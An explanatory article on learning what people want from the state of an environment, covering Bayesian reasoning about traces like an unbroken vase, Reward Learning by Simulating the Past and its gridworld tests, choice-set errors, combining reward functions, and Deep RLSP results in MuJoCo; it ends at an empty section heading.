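# Inferring What People Want from the State of a Shared Environment

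## What the state of a place can reveal about what people want

If a vase has stood unbroken for months in the middle of a busy corridor, the people who use the corridor probably want it intact. Anyone who walks past a fragile object several times a day, carrying bags or talking on the phone, will eventually knock it over unless they take care to avoid it. People have most likely been taking that care, and they would hardly do so unless they wanted the vase intact. An observer can infer this without having seen anyone walk down the corridor.

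Roboticists, psychologists, field researchers who study worn floors and household rubbish, and political scientists who work from vote totals all try to infer what people want from the *traces* they leave. A trace is a lasting change that someone's action, or deliberate restraint, leaves in an environment. The intact vase is a trace of restraint, because careless walkers would have left the corridor looking different.

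The vase example comes from research on household robots. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door but forgets to tell it not to break the vase on the way. People easily forget to mention wishes that are already satisfied, and they have a great many of them. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain the reasoning more plainly in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it already. If she hadn't cared, she would probably have broken it by accident. The remaining possibility is that she wants it intact. This argument is informal, but the researchers also built an algorithm on it, and most of what follows in this section examines exactly when it works.

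### How traces differ from other evidence

Most machine methods for learning what people want start from *demonstrations*, recorded sequences of someone's actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe to be the largest published application, a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. A recorded trip shows which way the traveller went at each junction, and a map shows the ways not taken. The observer of the vase has no such record and has to infer Alice's route, how often she visited and what alternatives she had from general knowledge of corridors and people.

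Another way to learn what people want is to ask them. Their answers can reveal preferences that no behaviour could. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences mentions the wish to win a particular lottery prize, which nobody gets to choose. But somebody has to think of the question, and people rarely think to mention wishes like not wanting a vase broken. What people report can also differ from what they do when something is at stake.

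Ratings and comparisons are narrower ways of asking people what they want. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formalises a rating as a number from a fixed range given to one stretch of behaviour. A comparison picks the better of two stretches. The answers bear directly on the question, but each one takes somebody's time. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) reports that teaching a simulated cheetah to run forward took 750 human comparisons of video clips. A trace requires no extra work from the person who left it, because it already exists.

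Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these kinds of evidence as a choice from a set of options. The learner infers which wishes would have made that choice a good one. In a comparison, the set has two options that everyone can see. In a demonstration, it contains every path the person might have taken, and for the state of a room, every state the room might have been in. Choices from larger sets can carry more information, but the learner has to guess what was in the set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. They also distinguish information that people communicate on purpose from information that they leak, and traces are mostly the second kind.

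The difference matters because someone who means to teach can remove ambiguity in advance. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have a robot replay one fixed motion while a person moves objects around until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion never changes, only the moved object can explain the edit. In one test, a cup stood beside a laptop, and the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. None of the four models tested could use corrections to the robot's arm to tell which object mattered. When only the laptop moved, one model learned something close to the right answer. The researchers generated the edits themselves, so the result does not show how ordinary users would edit a scene. Someone who tidies a desk to get on with their work holds nothing constant for an observer, so their tidying may have several explanations.

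### States, actions and rewards

Rawat and Rust describe the Markov decision process, a model that both economists and computer scientists use for problems like this. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where Alice is and whether the vase is standing or in pieces. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as stepping to the left. The *environment dynamics* are how the world changes, both by itself and in response to actions, expressed as the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* scores states by how much an agent wants them. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, so the value of an action includes the rewards it leads to later.

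Much of the argument about the vase depends on how the environment changes. Vases break when knocked and do not mend themselves, so one intact vase can be evidence of a long history of careful walking. Dust settles whether or not anyone wants it. Shah and Krasheninnikov distinguish the two cases by effort. If a condition took effort to bring about or maintain, a wish is needed to explain it, whereas dust would be on the vase under almost any wishes Alice might have. An observer who did not know that dust settles by itself would think Alice had deliberately made the vase dusty.

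Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, searches for behaviour that scores highly on a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, works back from behaviour to the reward function that best explains it. Rawat and Rust stress that more than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour. An observer who sees only a trace of the behaviour has to infer what happened as well as why.

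People are also inconsistent, and a single stumble should not convince an observer that Alice hates vases. Modellers therefore often assume a *Boltzmann-rational agent*, which picks better actions more often. Jeon and colleagues write the agent's probability of choosing an option as proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person picks the best option nearly every time.

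Suppose two routes down the corridor are equally convenient, but taking one of them breaks the vase. If Alice does not care about the vase, she takes each route half the time. If keeping it whole is worth three units of reward to her, and β is 1, the odds in favour of the safe route are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, so she takes it about 95% of the time.

### Five crossings

In a worked example, Alice crosses the corridor five times, and afterwards the vase is intact. The vase survives each crossing with probability 0.95 if she cares about it and 0.5 if she does not.

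The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, which Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, explains with unusually little machinery. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation. Here it is 0.5, since nothing yet favours either view of Alice. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. For five safe crossings it is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, if she cares, and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, if she does not. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis in the light of the observation:

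P(cares | intact) = (0.774 × 0.5) / (0.774 × 0.5 + 0.031 × 0.5) ≈ 0.96

The intact vase is about 25 times as probable if Alice cares about it as if she does not, so an observer who began by giving only a one-in-ten chance that she cares would finish at about 0.73. If the observer starts from even odds, the probability that she cares rises to 0.66 after one safe crossing, 0.78 after two and more than 0.99 after ten. Shah and colleagues likewise point out that the longer a vase has gone unbroken, the stronger the evidence that someone cared about it. A third hypothesis, that Alice wants the vase broken, can almost be ignored, because if she steered clear of it only 5% of the time, five safe crossings would have a probability of about three in ten million.

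Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each crossing is a fresh choice, but people have habits. If Alice chose a route on her first day and never reconsidered it, the next four crossings add no evidence, and the posterior stays at 0.66 however many times she crosses. Real behavior presumably falls somewhere between these two cases.

### Opportunity

If the vase is instead in a room that Alice never enters, it is equally likely to survive five days, or five years, whether or not she cares about it. The two likelihoods cancel, so the posterior stays at the prior of 0.5. The intact vase therefore gives no evidence about whether she cares, although it was strong evidence in the corridor.

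Stephens reaches the same rule by asking when the absence of evidence is evidence of absence. Sherlock Holmes concludes from a dog's silence that the intruder was no stranger, and a cabin owner concludes from untouched snow that no bear has called. These inferences are sound if the missing sign was more probable under one hypothesis than under the other. If a friend at the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is equally probable with or without a bear, so it is not evidence either way. Untrained people seem to reason this way. In two experiments, *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) found that their judgements about absences fitted a simple Bayesian model, in which an absence counts for more the less expected it was.

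The state of a place can reveal what a person wants only if they had the *opportunity* to make it different. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts an example from the philosopher and economist Amartya Sen. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be in the same nutritional state, but only the first has chosen not to eat. The same difficulty applies to full recordings of behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, notes that choices reveal what people value only relative to the options open to them and the information they had.

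The less opportunity people had to change a place, the less its state reveals about what they want. If a heavy vase stands against the wall of a wide corridor, it might survive each of Alice's crossings with probability 0.99 if she is indifferent to it and 0.999 if she cares. Five safe crossings would then raise an observer's probability that she cares from 0.50 to only 0.51. Other people can also erase the effects of what Alice did. If a caretaker replaces the vase every night, it will be whole every morning whether or not she broke it.

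The rule does not justify concluding that Alice doesn't care about something just because there is no evidence that she does. Shah and colleagues had this problem in a simulated room where the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. Their algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked straight through the vase on its way to its goal. They also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, although human action did not put it there. A method that looks only for the results of human effort will miss this important preference.

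The observer must also have been able to notice if things had gone otherwise. *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* describes a shopper who smells no durian, a strong-smelling fruit, and sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working before deciding that the shop has none. Similarly, if somebody promptly sweeps up any broken vases in the corridor, a visitor who examines only the vases still standing will find them all intact, however careless the household is.

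### Three questions

The five-crossings example assumed that Alice was the one using the corridor and that she had crossed it five times. With most traces, the observer has to work these things out. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), two psychologists who study how people reason about objects, divide the task into three questions: did a person cause this, what did they do, and why? A machine or a social scientist has to answer the same questions as an ordinary onlooker.

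One example is a vulture's wing bone found in a German cave in 2008. It has a V-shaped notch at one end and a series of evenly rounded holes. Accidental damage is unlikely to look so regular, which suggests that a person cut and bored the bone. A replica produced recognisable notes when someone blew through it and covered different holes, so the person probably made the bone into a flute, some 40,000 years ago.

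The vase in the corridor may be intact because Alice was careful or because a blob of glue held its base in place. If she was careful, she may have walked around it or started using the back stairs. Even if we knew that she was careful and which route she took, we still wouldn't know why she took care. She may be fond of the vase, fear its owner's temper, or not want to sweep up the pieces. Any of these motives could explain the intact vase, but they predict different behaviour once the owner moves out.

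Beliefs further complicate the third question. A chest with several open drawers suggests that someone was looking for something and did not know where it was, so the drawers reflect that person's ignorance as much as their wishes. If the vase were broken, Alice might not have cared about it, or might never have noticed it. Demonstrations have this weakness too. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that they cannot show whether a person did not care about some feature of a task or was not paying attention to it.

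Which question is hardest to answer depends on the kind of trace. For a single state, such as the vase, it is usually the second, because many different histories could have led to the same state. Arrangements are easier in that respect. Shoes do not line themselves up at an entrance, as Jeon and colleagues remark, so a person was certainly involved, and the difficulty is finding the rule that the person was following and would want followed with the next pair. Wear, such as a bare strip across a lawn, reflects choices repeated over many visits, as does the lack of wear on a carpet that lies on the shorter route, but usually neither shows who made those choices. With totals, such as vote counts and market shares, the action is already known, since each person counted either voted or bought something. But totals don't show which person made which choice, and very different mixtures of individual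 wishes can produce the same total.

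## Inferring a reward function from a single observed state

Alice may have been using a room for months before a robot first enters it, but the robot sees only the room's current state. Shah and colleagues consider every history that could have led to that state. Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, takes a candidate reward function, works out how Alice would probably have behaved if that were her reward function, and calculates how likely that behaviour was to produce the observed state. It then adjusts the reward function to make that state more probable, and repeats.

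Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) used the idea of summing over unseen behaviour earlier, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*. In their example, Alice can take several routes to work, each with different scenery, and an observer knows only how long her journey took. To judge a guess about her taste in scenery, their method considers every route she might have taken. For each route, it multiplies the probability that she would take it, given that taste, by the probability that it would produce the recorded duration. It then adds up the results. The state of a room is a similar summary, since it keeps only the last moment of a history. Shah and colleagues describe their own problem as an instance of inferring rewards from summary data.

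Kangasrääsiö and Kaski tested the method on simulated travellers who crossed a grid of different terrains, recording only where each traveller started and how many steps the trip took. Summing over every possible path became too slow as the grid grew, so they also simulated a sample of paths and checked how well those matched the records. On small grids, sampling recovered the travellers' dislike of each terrain about as accurately as the full sum. They then fitted a model of eye and hand movements to the times real people took to find an item in a drop-down menu. When the item was in the menu, the model took 980 milliseconds on average and the people took 970, but the model made 3.1 eye movements and the people made 2.2. Matching the search times therefore did not guarantee that the model described the underlying behaviour correctly.

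### From a reward function to a final state

Shah and colleagues describe each state by a short list of *features*, which they choose by hand. In the vase room, the features are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each of the doors. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of its features:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. A negative weight on broken vases means that Alice dislikes them. Restricting the reward to a few features is important because otherwise the robot could infer a rule that gives one point to the exact state it found and none to any other. That rule would explain the observation very well but would be useless for deciding what to do next.

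The next step is to predict Alice's behaviour from her weights. She is a Boltzmann-rational agent who chooses again at every step. The algorithm calculates the values of her actions backwards from the moment the robot arrives:

Q_t(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_t+1(s′)

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a)

Q_t(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s at time t. It equals the reward for s plus the average value of the next state under the environment dynamics P(s′ | s, a). V_t(s) is the value of being in state s, computed as a "soft" maximum of Q_t(s, a) over the available actions. It is close to the value of the best action when that action is much better than the rest, and somewhat higher when several are about equally good. Alice takes action a with probability exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)).

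Multiplying these probabilities along a path, together with the probabilities of the environment's responses, gives the probability of the whole path. The likelihood of the observed state s₀ is then a sum over all the pasts that end there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

A small example shows what the recursion adds to the five crossings of the previous section. Suppose Alice crosses a room twice, each time going around the vase or through it. The only feature is whether the vase is broken, and nobody can mend it. Of the four possible pairs of moves, only one leaves the vase whole. If Alice is indifferent (θ = 0), all four are equally likely, so the vase stays whole with probability 0.25. If she loses one unit of reward for each moment the vase is broken (θ = −1), she goes around it with probability 0.83 on the first crossing and 0.73 on the second, so the vase stays whole with probability 0.61.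 She is more careful on the first crossing because a vase that breaks early stays broken for longer.

At θ = −2 the probability rises to 0.85, and it keeps rising towards 1 as the weight falls, so maximising the likelihood alone would lower the weight without limit. Shah and colleagues prevent this with a Gaussian prior, a bell curve that makes extreme weights improbable before the robot has seen anything. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best weight in the example is about −0.73.

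### Finding the best weights

With more features, the algorithm searches for the best weights by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving them a little in whichever direction makes the observed state more probable. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does the same for a demonstration, by comparing the features along the demonstrated path with those Alice would be expected to encounter under the current weights. In the example, an indifferent Alice would spend an average of 1.25 moments with a broken vase, whereas the path that leaves the vase whole contains none. The difference is −1.25, so the weight should fall. At θ = −1, the expected number is only 0.55, so the weight should fall by less.

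Chance complicates the comparison. If Alice puts a glass on a wobbly table and it happens to survive, its survival says less about her wishes than her decision to put it there. Shah and colleagues derive an exact gradient that allows for this. Each step of a path contributes

g_t(s, a) = f(s) + E[F_t+1(s′)] − F_t(s)

where F_t(s) is the total of each feature that Alice would be expected to encounter from state s onwards. The middle term averages over everything that might have followed her action, so the gradient does not treat a lucky outcome as something she chose.

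A robot that sees only the final state has no demonstration to compare with anything. The algorithm therefore makes the comparison for every past that fits and takes a weighted average:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | s₀, θ) ∇ ln p(past | θ)

The weight on each past is its probability given the observed state and the current θ. In the two-crossing example, only one past fits the observed state. In a real room, some of the pasts that fit would include crossing the carpet and others would not, so their effects on the carpet's reward weight would partly cancel.

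Listing the pasts one by one is hopeless even in a small world. Four possible moves at each of twenty steps give more than a trillion sequences. Shah and colleagues avoid this with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. It works here because all the pasts that reach the same state at the same time face the same future, so the computer can merge them. A backward pass calculates Alice's values, her action probabilities and the expected features F. A forward pass then keeps two running totals for each state at each time. One is p_t(s), the probability that Alice has reached the state, and the other is G_t(s), the probability-weighted sum of the gradients of all the pasts that lead there. Each step updates the second total by

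G_t+1(s′) = Σ_s,a P(s′ | s, a) π_t(a | s) [p_t(s) g_t(s, a) + G_t(s)]

where π_t(a | s) is the probability that Alice takes action a. When the pass reaches the present, dividing G₀(s₀) by p(s₀) gives the gradient. The algorithm changes θ slightly and runs both passes again. The work now grows in proportion to the length of the past instead of exponentially, although the computer still has to visit every possible state, which rules out larger environments unless learned models replace the exhaustive calculation.

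The search produces a single set of weights. Shah and colleagues also wrote a version that draws many reward functions from the posterior, but it was slower and noisier in early trials, so they did not pursue it. With a single set and a prior centred on zero, a weight near zero can mean either that Alice is indifferent to something or that the room contains no evidence about whether she cares. A range of plausible weights would help the robot distinguish these cases, and it could then ask Alice about the weights that remain uncertain.

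### Tests in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in gridworlds, simulated rooms divided into squares. They gave the robot an incomplete reward function, added the inferred one, and measured how much of the true reward the robot collected. They didn't use the inferred reward alone because the algorithm assumes that Alice was pursuing her own wishes when she produced the observed state. It will therefore very probably give that state the highest score, and a robot that can stand still will then do so.

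They compared their robot with three others. The first followed only the assigned reward. The second also had an impact penalty, which reduced its reward whenever the features differed from those it had found on arrival. The third used relative reachability, which penalises making states harder to reach than if the robot had done nothing. The researchers tuned the balance between the assigned reward and the added term for every method, and in these first tests they told the algorithm where Alice had started.

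| Test | Assigned reward only | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Apples | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeded | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeded |
| Batteries, hard | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
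| Far-away vase | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

In the first room, the one with the purple door, Alice had walked to another door without breaking the vase. The algorithm inferred a negative weight on broken vases, so the robot went around the vase. Both penalties also made the robot go around it, one because breaking the vase would change the number of broken vases and the other because no later action could restore it. The algorithm also gave carpets a small positive weight, only because most routes to Alice's door crossed them.

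The second room added a toy train that moved around a track and broke if the robot stepped on it. The train had moved constantly while Alice was there, but its position did not help explain anything she had done, so the algorithm gave no weight to any particular position. It gave negative weights to broken trains and broken vases. The robot with the deviation penalty immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. Relative reachability avoided this mistake because breaking the train is irreversible.

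The apple test had no assigned task. Three apple trees stood beside a basket that had been empty when Alice started and now held two apples. The algorithm inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative one on apples left on the trees and a small positive one on carrying an apple, and the robot continued harvesting. The robots penalised for changing the environment did not harvest, because the penalty could only discourage actions and they had no other reason to act.

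In the battery tests, the train needed a new battery every ten steps or it stopped. There were two batteries in the room when Alice started. When the robot arrived, one was left and the train was still running. The true reward was for being at the purple door and keeping the train running. The assigned reward included both in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties counted using up a battery as a *side effect*, a change outside the assigned task, so neither robot with a penalty kept the train running in the hard version. The robot that simulated the past stayed at the purple door and left only to deliver the battery.

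It did so because the algorithm had inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and also that she disliked having batteries around. The only way to get rid of a battery was to put it in the train, so either wish would have led to almost the same behaviour. The second inference was wrong. It did no harm in this room, but in a room with a dustbin, a robot with the same weights might throw the batteries away.

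The algorithm failed only on the far-away vase from the previous section. Alice had started in the bottom left corner and could have broken the vase only by taking a long detour, so the pasts in which she broke it contributed almost nothing to the likelihood. The penalty-based robots did better here because they ignored her route. Shah and colleagues designed these worlds to show the properties of their method, so five successes out of six don't indicate how often it would work in a real house. However, the tests do separate effects that a general penalty on change treats the same.

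### Mistakes about Alice's past

A robot will rarely know where Alice started, so Shah and colleagues reran the tests with every possible starting state equally likely. The robot succeeded in every test, though the weights changed. In the first room, the weight on broken vases became less negative because Alice never came near the vase in many of the added histories. The spurious liking for carpets also disappeared, since many of those histories avoided them. The weight on apples in the basket shrank because some of the apples might have been there already.

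In the far-away vase example, Alice started in the corner, but the robot's model allowed a wider range of starting points, including the purple door. Her shortest route from that door would have led through the vase, so the robot treated the intact vase as evidence that she had avoided it, and walked around it. This was the right answer, but the robot inferred it from routes Alice never took. If she had been indifferent to the vase, the room would have looked the same and the robot would have drawn the same conclusion. The error may be a good one to make as a precaution, but it doesn't make the vase any better as evidence of what Alice wants.

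The algorithm also requires as input how long Alice had been active. If this time is set too short, performance gets worse, because one or two actions could have served many different goals. If it is set too long, inferences about what Alice wanted to avoid remain accurate, because the extra time only strengthens the evidence that she was careful, but inferences about her tasks get worse. For example, if Alice collected only two apples in a hundred steps, she cannot have wanted apples very much. In the battery world, if the assumed past is a hundred steps, the only explanation for the running train is that Alice waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, which hardly any reward function would make sensible.

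In these tests, when the length was badly wrong, the robot did about as well as it would have with the assigned reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside gridworlds, because people make long plans and a robot may see only part of one. The recursion makes this worse, since it stops when the robot arrives and assigns no value to anything later. If a robot arrived while Alice was cooking and found chopped onions on the worktop, it could explain them only as something she wanted for their own sake, because its model would not include the dinner.

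### The state as a choice

In the framework of Jeon and colleagues, the robot can read the room more directly, as Alice's choice of the present state over all the others. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, define the options as the states she could have reached in the time available. To score a state, the robot takes all the pasts that end in it, counts them equally and averages their total reward, written R(s). The probability of the observed state is then

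P(s₀ | θ) = exp(β R(s₀)) / Σ_s exp(β R(s))

Jeon and colleagues call this almost the same as the original likelihood. However, the original calculates the probability of each past and then adds those probabilities, whereas the new version averages the rewards before converting them into probabilities.

The example with two crossings shows that the difference can matter. With β = 1, the probability of a whole vase is 0.5 if Alice is indifferent and 0.84 if θ = −1, compared with 0.25 and 0.61 in the original. A whole vase therefore favours the careful Alice by a factor of only 1.7 in the new version, down from about 2.4. This happens because the choice formula makes an indifferent Alice equally likely to end up in any state, however many pasts lead there. Her probabilities therefore no longer reflect the fact that three of the four pairs of moves break the vase, and much of the intuitive argument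 that a careless person would have broken it by now depends on that fact.

Freedman and colleagues show that a robot can misjudge what a person wants if it is wrong about which options the person considered. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

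Freedman and colleagues measured the errors a robot makes when it is wrong about which options a person had. They used gridworlds containing lava, and the robot learned from demonstrations rather than states. In the worst cases, the simulated person had only bad routes and took the least bad, but the robot's list of possible routes contained only better ones. The robot concluded that the person liked long walks and lava, when the person disliked both. When the robot's list wrongly included a better route, the average loss of reward was 0.23 if the list also contained all the person's real options and 2.06 if it left some out. A few very large losses produced much of the 2.06 average, and the median loss was zero in both groups. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards listing too many options rather than too few.

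The same error could occur with a trace. If Alice keeps everything on the lower shelves because she can't reach the upper ones, a robot that believes she can reach them will infer that she prefers low storage.

### Adding the inferred reward to the assigned one

Once the robot has an estimate of Alice's wishes, it still has a job to do. Shah and colleagues simply add the two reward functions:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

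The assigned reward is θ_spec, and λ sets its weight. It tends to conflict with the inferred reward, which favours the room as it is, because people usually give a robot a task when they want something to change. Shah and Krasheninnikov use the example of a messy room. Alice has apparently been content with the mess, so the inferred reward will not favour tidying it, even if she has just asked for that. Shah calls this a "status quo bias" in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* and concludes that the robot will usually need other evidence about what she wants before it changes anything.

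Another approach is to use the assigned reward as the starting point and update it using the observed state. Shah and colleagues tried this by centring the Gaussian prior on θ_spec. They point out that this prior is wrong in a predictable way, because it treats Alice's instruction as the best first guess at what she was pursuing before the robot came, although she probably gave the instruction because she wanted something different from what was already there. A prior that accounted for this would give the instruction too little weight, and the robot would no longer do its job. In the vase, train and battery worlds, this method and the additive method performed about equally well, with the additive method perhaps slightly more robust.

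Another possibility is to split the inferred reward into the task Alice was doing, such as walking to the black door, and what she wanted to leave unchanged along the way. The robot could then drop her task, keep her precautions and add its own instructions. It would be hard to separate the two from a single room, so Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest observing several people with different tasks, or one person whose tasks change. The precautions should be what the cases have in common. Separating them from the task would also address a worry raised by the apple test, that a robot may continue a task it has inferred when Alice has asked for something else.

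Adding reward functions also hides any disagreement between them. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. The options are nine hours for $1, five hours for $2, two hours for $6 and one hour for $9. The reward function based on her words puts nine times as much weight on an hour as on a dollar, and the one based on her past purchases does the reverse. If the assistant adds the two with equal weight, it books the five-hour flight, which neither function would select alone, and has no reason to ask Alice whether she cares more about time or price.

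Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer to keep a range of reward functions. Their method simulates an agent that sometimes pursues one reward and sometimes the other, in varying proportions, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward function that explains each mixture. They prove that a robot following any of these inferred functions will satisfy Alice's true wishes at least as well as it would by following the worse of the two original rewards. That guarantee is weak if both originals are bad, so they also propose a version that mixes the weights feature by feature, which loses the guarantee but has a better chance of including the true reward.

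The researchers tested these methods in a simulated kitchen and penalised any single action that would leave the robot unable to satisfy one of the candidate rewards later. When one reward favoured cake and the other avocado toast, the robot was supposed to make dough, which both recipes need, and then stop. The new methods were the least likely to let the reward for toast override the one for cake, though they occasionally left the robot doing nothing. In those trials the researchers had written both rewards by hand. When they instead inferred one from the state of the kitchen, a cake on the counter produced a weight of about 0.1 on cakes. The assigned reward also favoured cake, so the two rewards agreed and nearly every method passed the test, including simply adding the rewards together.

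## Simulating the past with learned models

The method of Shah and colleagues works only if a computer can visit every possible state of the environment. This is feasible for a small grid with a vase and a few doors, but not for the simulated cheetah, a flat two-legged robot that researchers use to test learning methods. The cheetah's state consists of 17 numbers, which describe the positions and speeds of its body and joints. Even if each number had only ten possible values, there would be 10¹⁷ states, and a computer that handled a billion of them a second would need about three years for a single step of the forward pass. The positions and speeds actually vary continuously, so no computer could list every state.

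Almost all of those states are irrelevant to any one observation. For example, very few pasts could have ended with the cheetah balanced on its front leg. Lindner and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced the full sum with a sample. Their method, Deep RLSP (Deep Reward Learning by Simulating the Past), works backwards from the observed state to generate a limited number of pasts that probably led to it.

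### Working backwards

Deep RLSP uses two learned models to simulate each step into the past. The *inverse policy* takes a state and predicts the action the person took just before reaching it. The *inverse dynamics* model takes the state and that action and predicts the previous state. If Alice is standing at the purple door, the inverse policy might predict that she stepped to the right. The inverse dynamics model would then predict that she had been one square to the left and that the vase was whole, as it is now, since a broken vase cannot mend itself. Alternating between the two models produces a past of any length.

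Both models are neural networks trained on recorded moves. For the inverse dynamics, recordings of an agent moving at random can be enough, because the physics doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But the physics doesn't always determine the previous state. If the vase is in pieces, it may have broken just now or long ago, and the model's prediction depends only on which was more common in its training data. The inverse policy depends on what Alice wants, so the computer has to retrain it whenever the estimate of her wishes changes.

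The sampled pasts then replace the sum in the gradient. If every action has a predictable result, most of the terms in the exact gradient cancel when the steps of a past are added up, and only two totals remain:

change in θ ∝ (features along the backward path) − (features expected on a forward path from the same starting point)

The forward path shows what Alice would do if the current weights were right. As AIhub explains, the update raises the weights on features that appear in the backward paths and lowers the weights on those that appear in the forward ones. When chance plays a large role in the world, the terms do not cancel exactly, and simple subtraction would count a glass that survived on a wobbly table by luck as one that Alice had kept safe.

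### One update with the vase

Suppose again that Alice crosses the room twice, the only feature is whether the vase is broken, and that feature's weight starts at 0. The vase is whole now, so it was whole throughout every simulated past, and the backward total is 0.

Next, the computer returns to the start of those pasts and simulates an indifferent Alice walking forward. Suppose it does this four times and happens to draw each possible pair of moves once. In two runs she breaks the vase on the first crossing, so each of those runs has two moments with a broken vase. In another she breaks it on the second crossing, which gives one such moment, and in the last she never breaks it. The average is 1.25 moments per run, so the difference is 0 − 1.25 = −1.25, the same as the exact gradient for this example. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to −0.125.

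Because the runs are sampled, another four could easily have averaged 0.75 or 1.75, and the weight would then have moved by less or more. The computer now trains Alice on the new weight, which makes her slightly more careful, then retrains the inverse policy on her behaviour and repeats the process. If the room also had a carpet, and Alice crossed it as often in the backward runs as in the forward ones, the carpet's weight would stay at zero.

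### Learning the features and lengthening the past

Shah and colleagues wrote the features of their gridworlds by hand. This is hard to do for a running cheetah, so Deep RLSP has to learn the features, and it cannot do so from the observed state alone because a single state contains no variation. A network trained on only one picture of a room has no basis for separating the vase from the floor, or for representing a broken vase at all. It could also learn to reward only the exact state observed, which would be useless.

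Deep RLSP instead learns its features from recordings of an agent moving around the environment. The features come from a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the state from those numbers. The recordings need no labels, but they must include the kinds of state that matter. For balancing a pole on a cart, the training data included runs by an expert. An agent that moves at random drops the pole almost immediately, so its recordings would contain few examples of balancing. By the same reasoning, a household robot would need some experience of broken vases, presumably from a simulator, before it could infer that Alice avoids breaking them.

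Longer pasts are also harder to simulate. Each step backwards starts from the model's previous guess, so a small error early on moves later guesses further from anything that could have happened. Lindner and colleagues start with very short pasts and lengthen them gradually, so that the weights and the inverse policy can improve before the algorithm relies on longer ones. They stopped at ten steps because thirty gave worse results. This seriously limits a method based on traces, since a ten-step past leaves out most of the long history that makes an intact vase strong evidence.

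People do no extra work to provide the observed state, but the method takes a lot of computation because it has to keep retraining an agent by reinforcement learning as the reward weights change. It also needs an accurate simulator for the forward runs, since Lindner and colleagues could not get it to work with a learned forward model.

### Results from 2021

Lindner and colleagues ran their main tests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with trained agents in place of people. They trained an agent on the true reward for a task, took one, ten or fifty states from its behaviour, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. They ran each test three times.

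One comparison was with GAIL, an imitation method from 2016. GAIL trains a network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and rewards the learner when the network cannot tell them apart. In these tests GAIL received the demonstrator's actions as well as the states. The other comparison, AverageFeatures, is much simpler and does not simulate the past. It uses the features of the observed state as reward weights, averaging them if there are several states, so the learner scores well by being in states that resemble the ones observed.

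| Task | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | Partial success, very uneven between runs | Failed | Succeeded |
| Cheetah running forward | Partial success | Partial success | Failed |
| Cheetah running backward | Partial success, about 5,700 points from one state | Strong success, about 12,400 points from one state | Poor |

Deep RLSP also taught a one-legged hopping robot to move forward, though its policies were generally worse than the ones trained on the true reward. Results on the pole-balancing task varied so much between runs that three runs per setting are too few to show whether fifty states were better than one. According to AIhub, the cheetah tasks are easier than they sound because a MuJoCo state includes speeds as well as positions, so a single state shows which way the robot is moving.

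Lindner and colleagues also tested Deep RLSP on skills that are hard to describe with a reward function. The skills, a cheetah balancing on its front leg and another jumping, came from a program that discovers distinct behaviours without being given a goal. Deep RLSP learned a recognisable version of the balancing from one state, although the cheetah's head sometimes touched the ground. There was no true reward to measure against, so the researchers judged these skills by watching videos.

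### When the past has to be simulated

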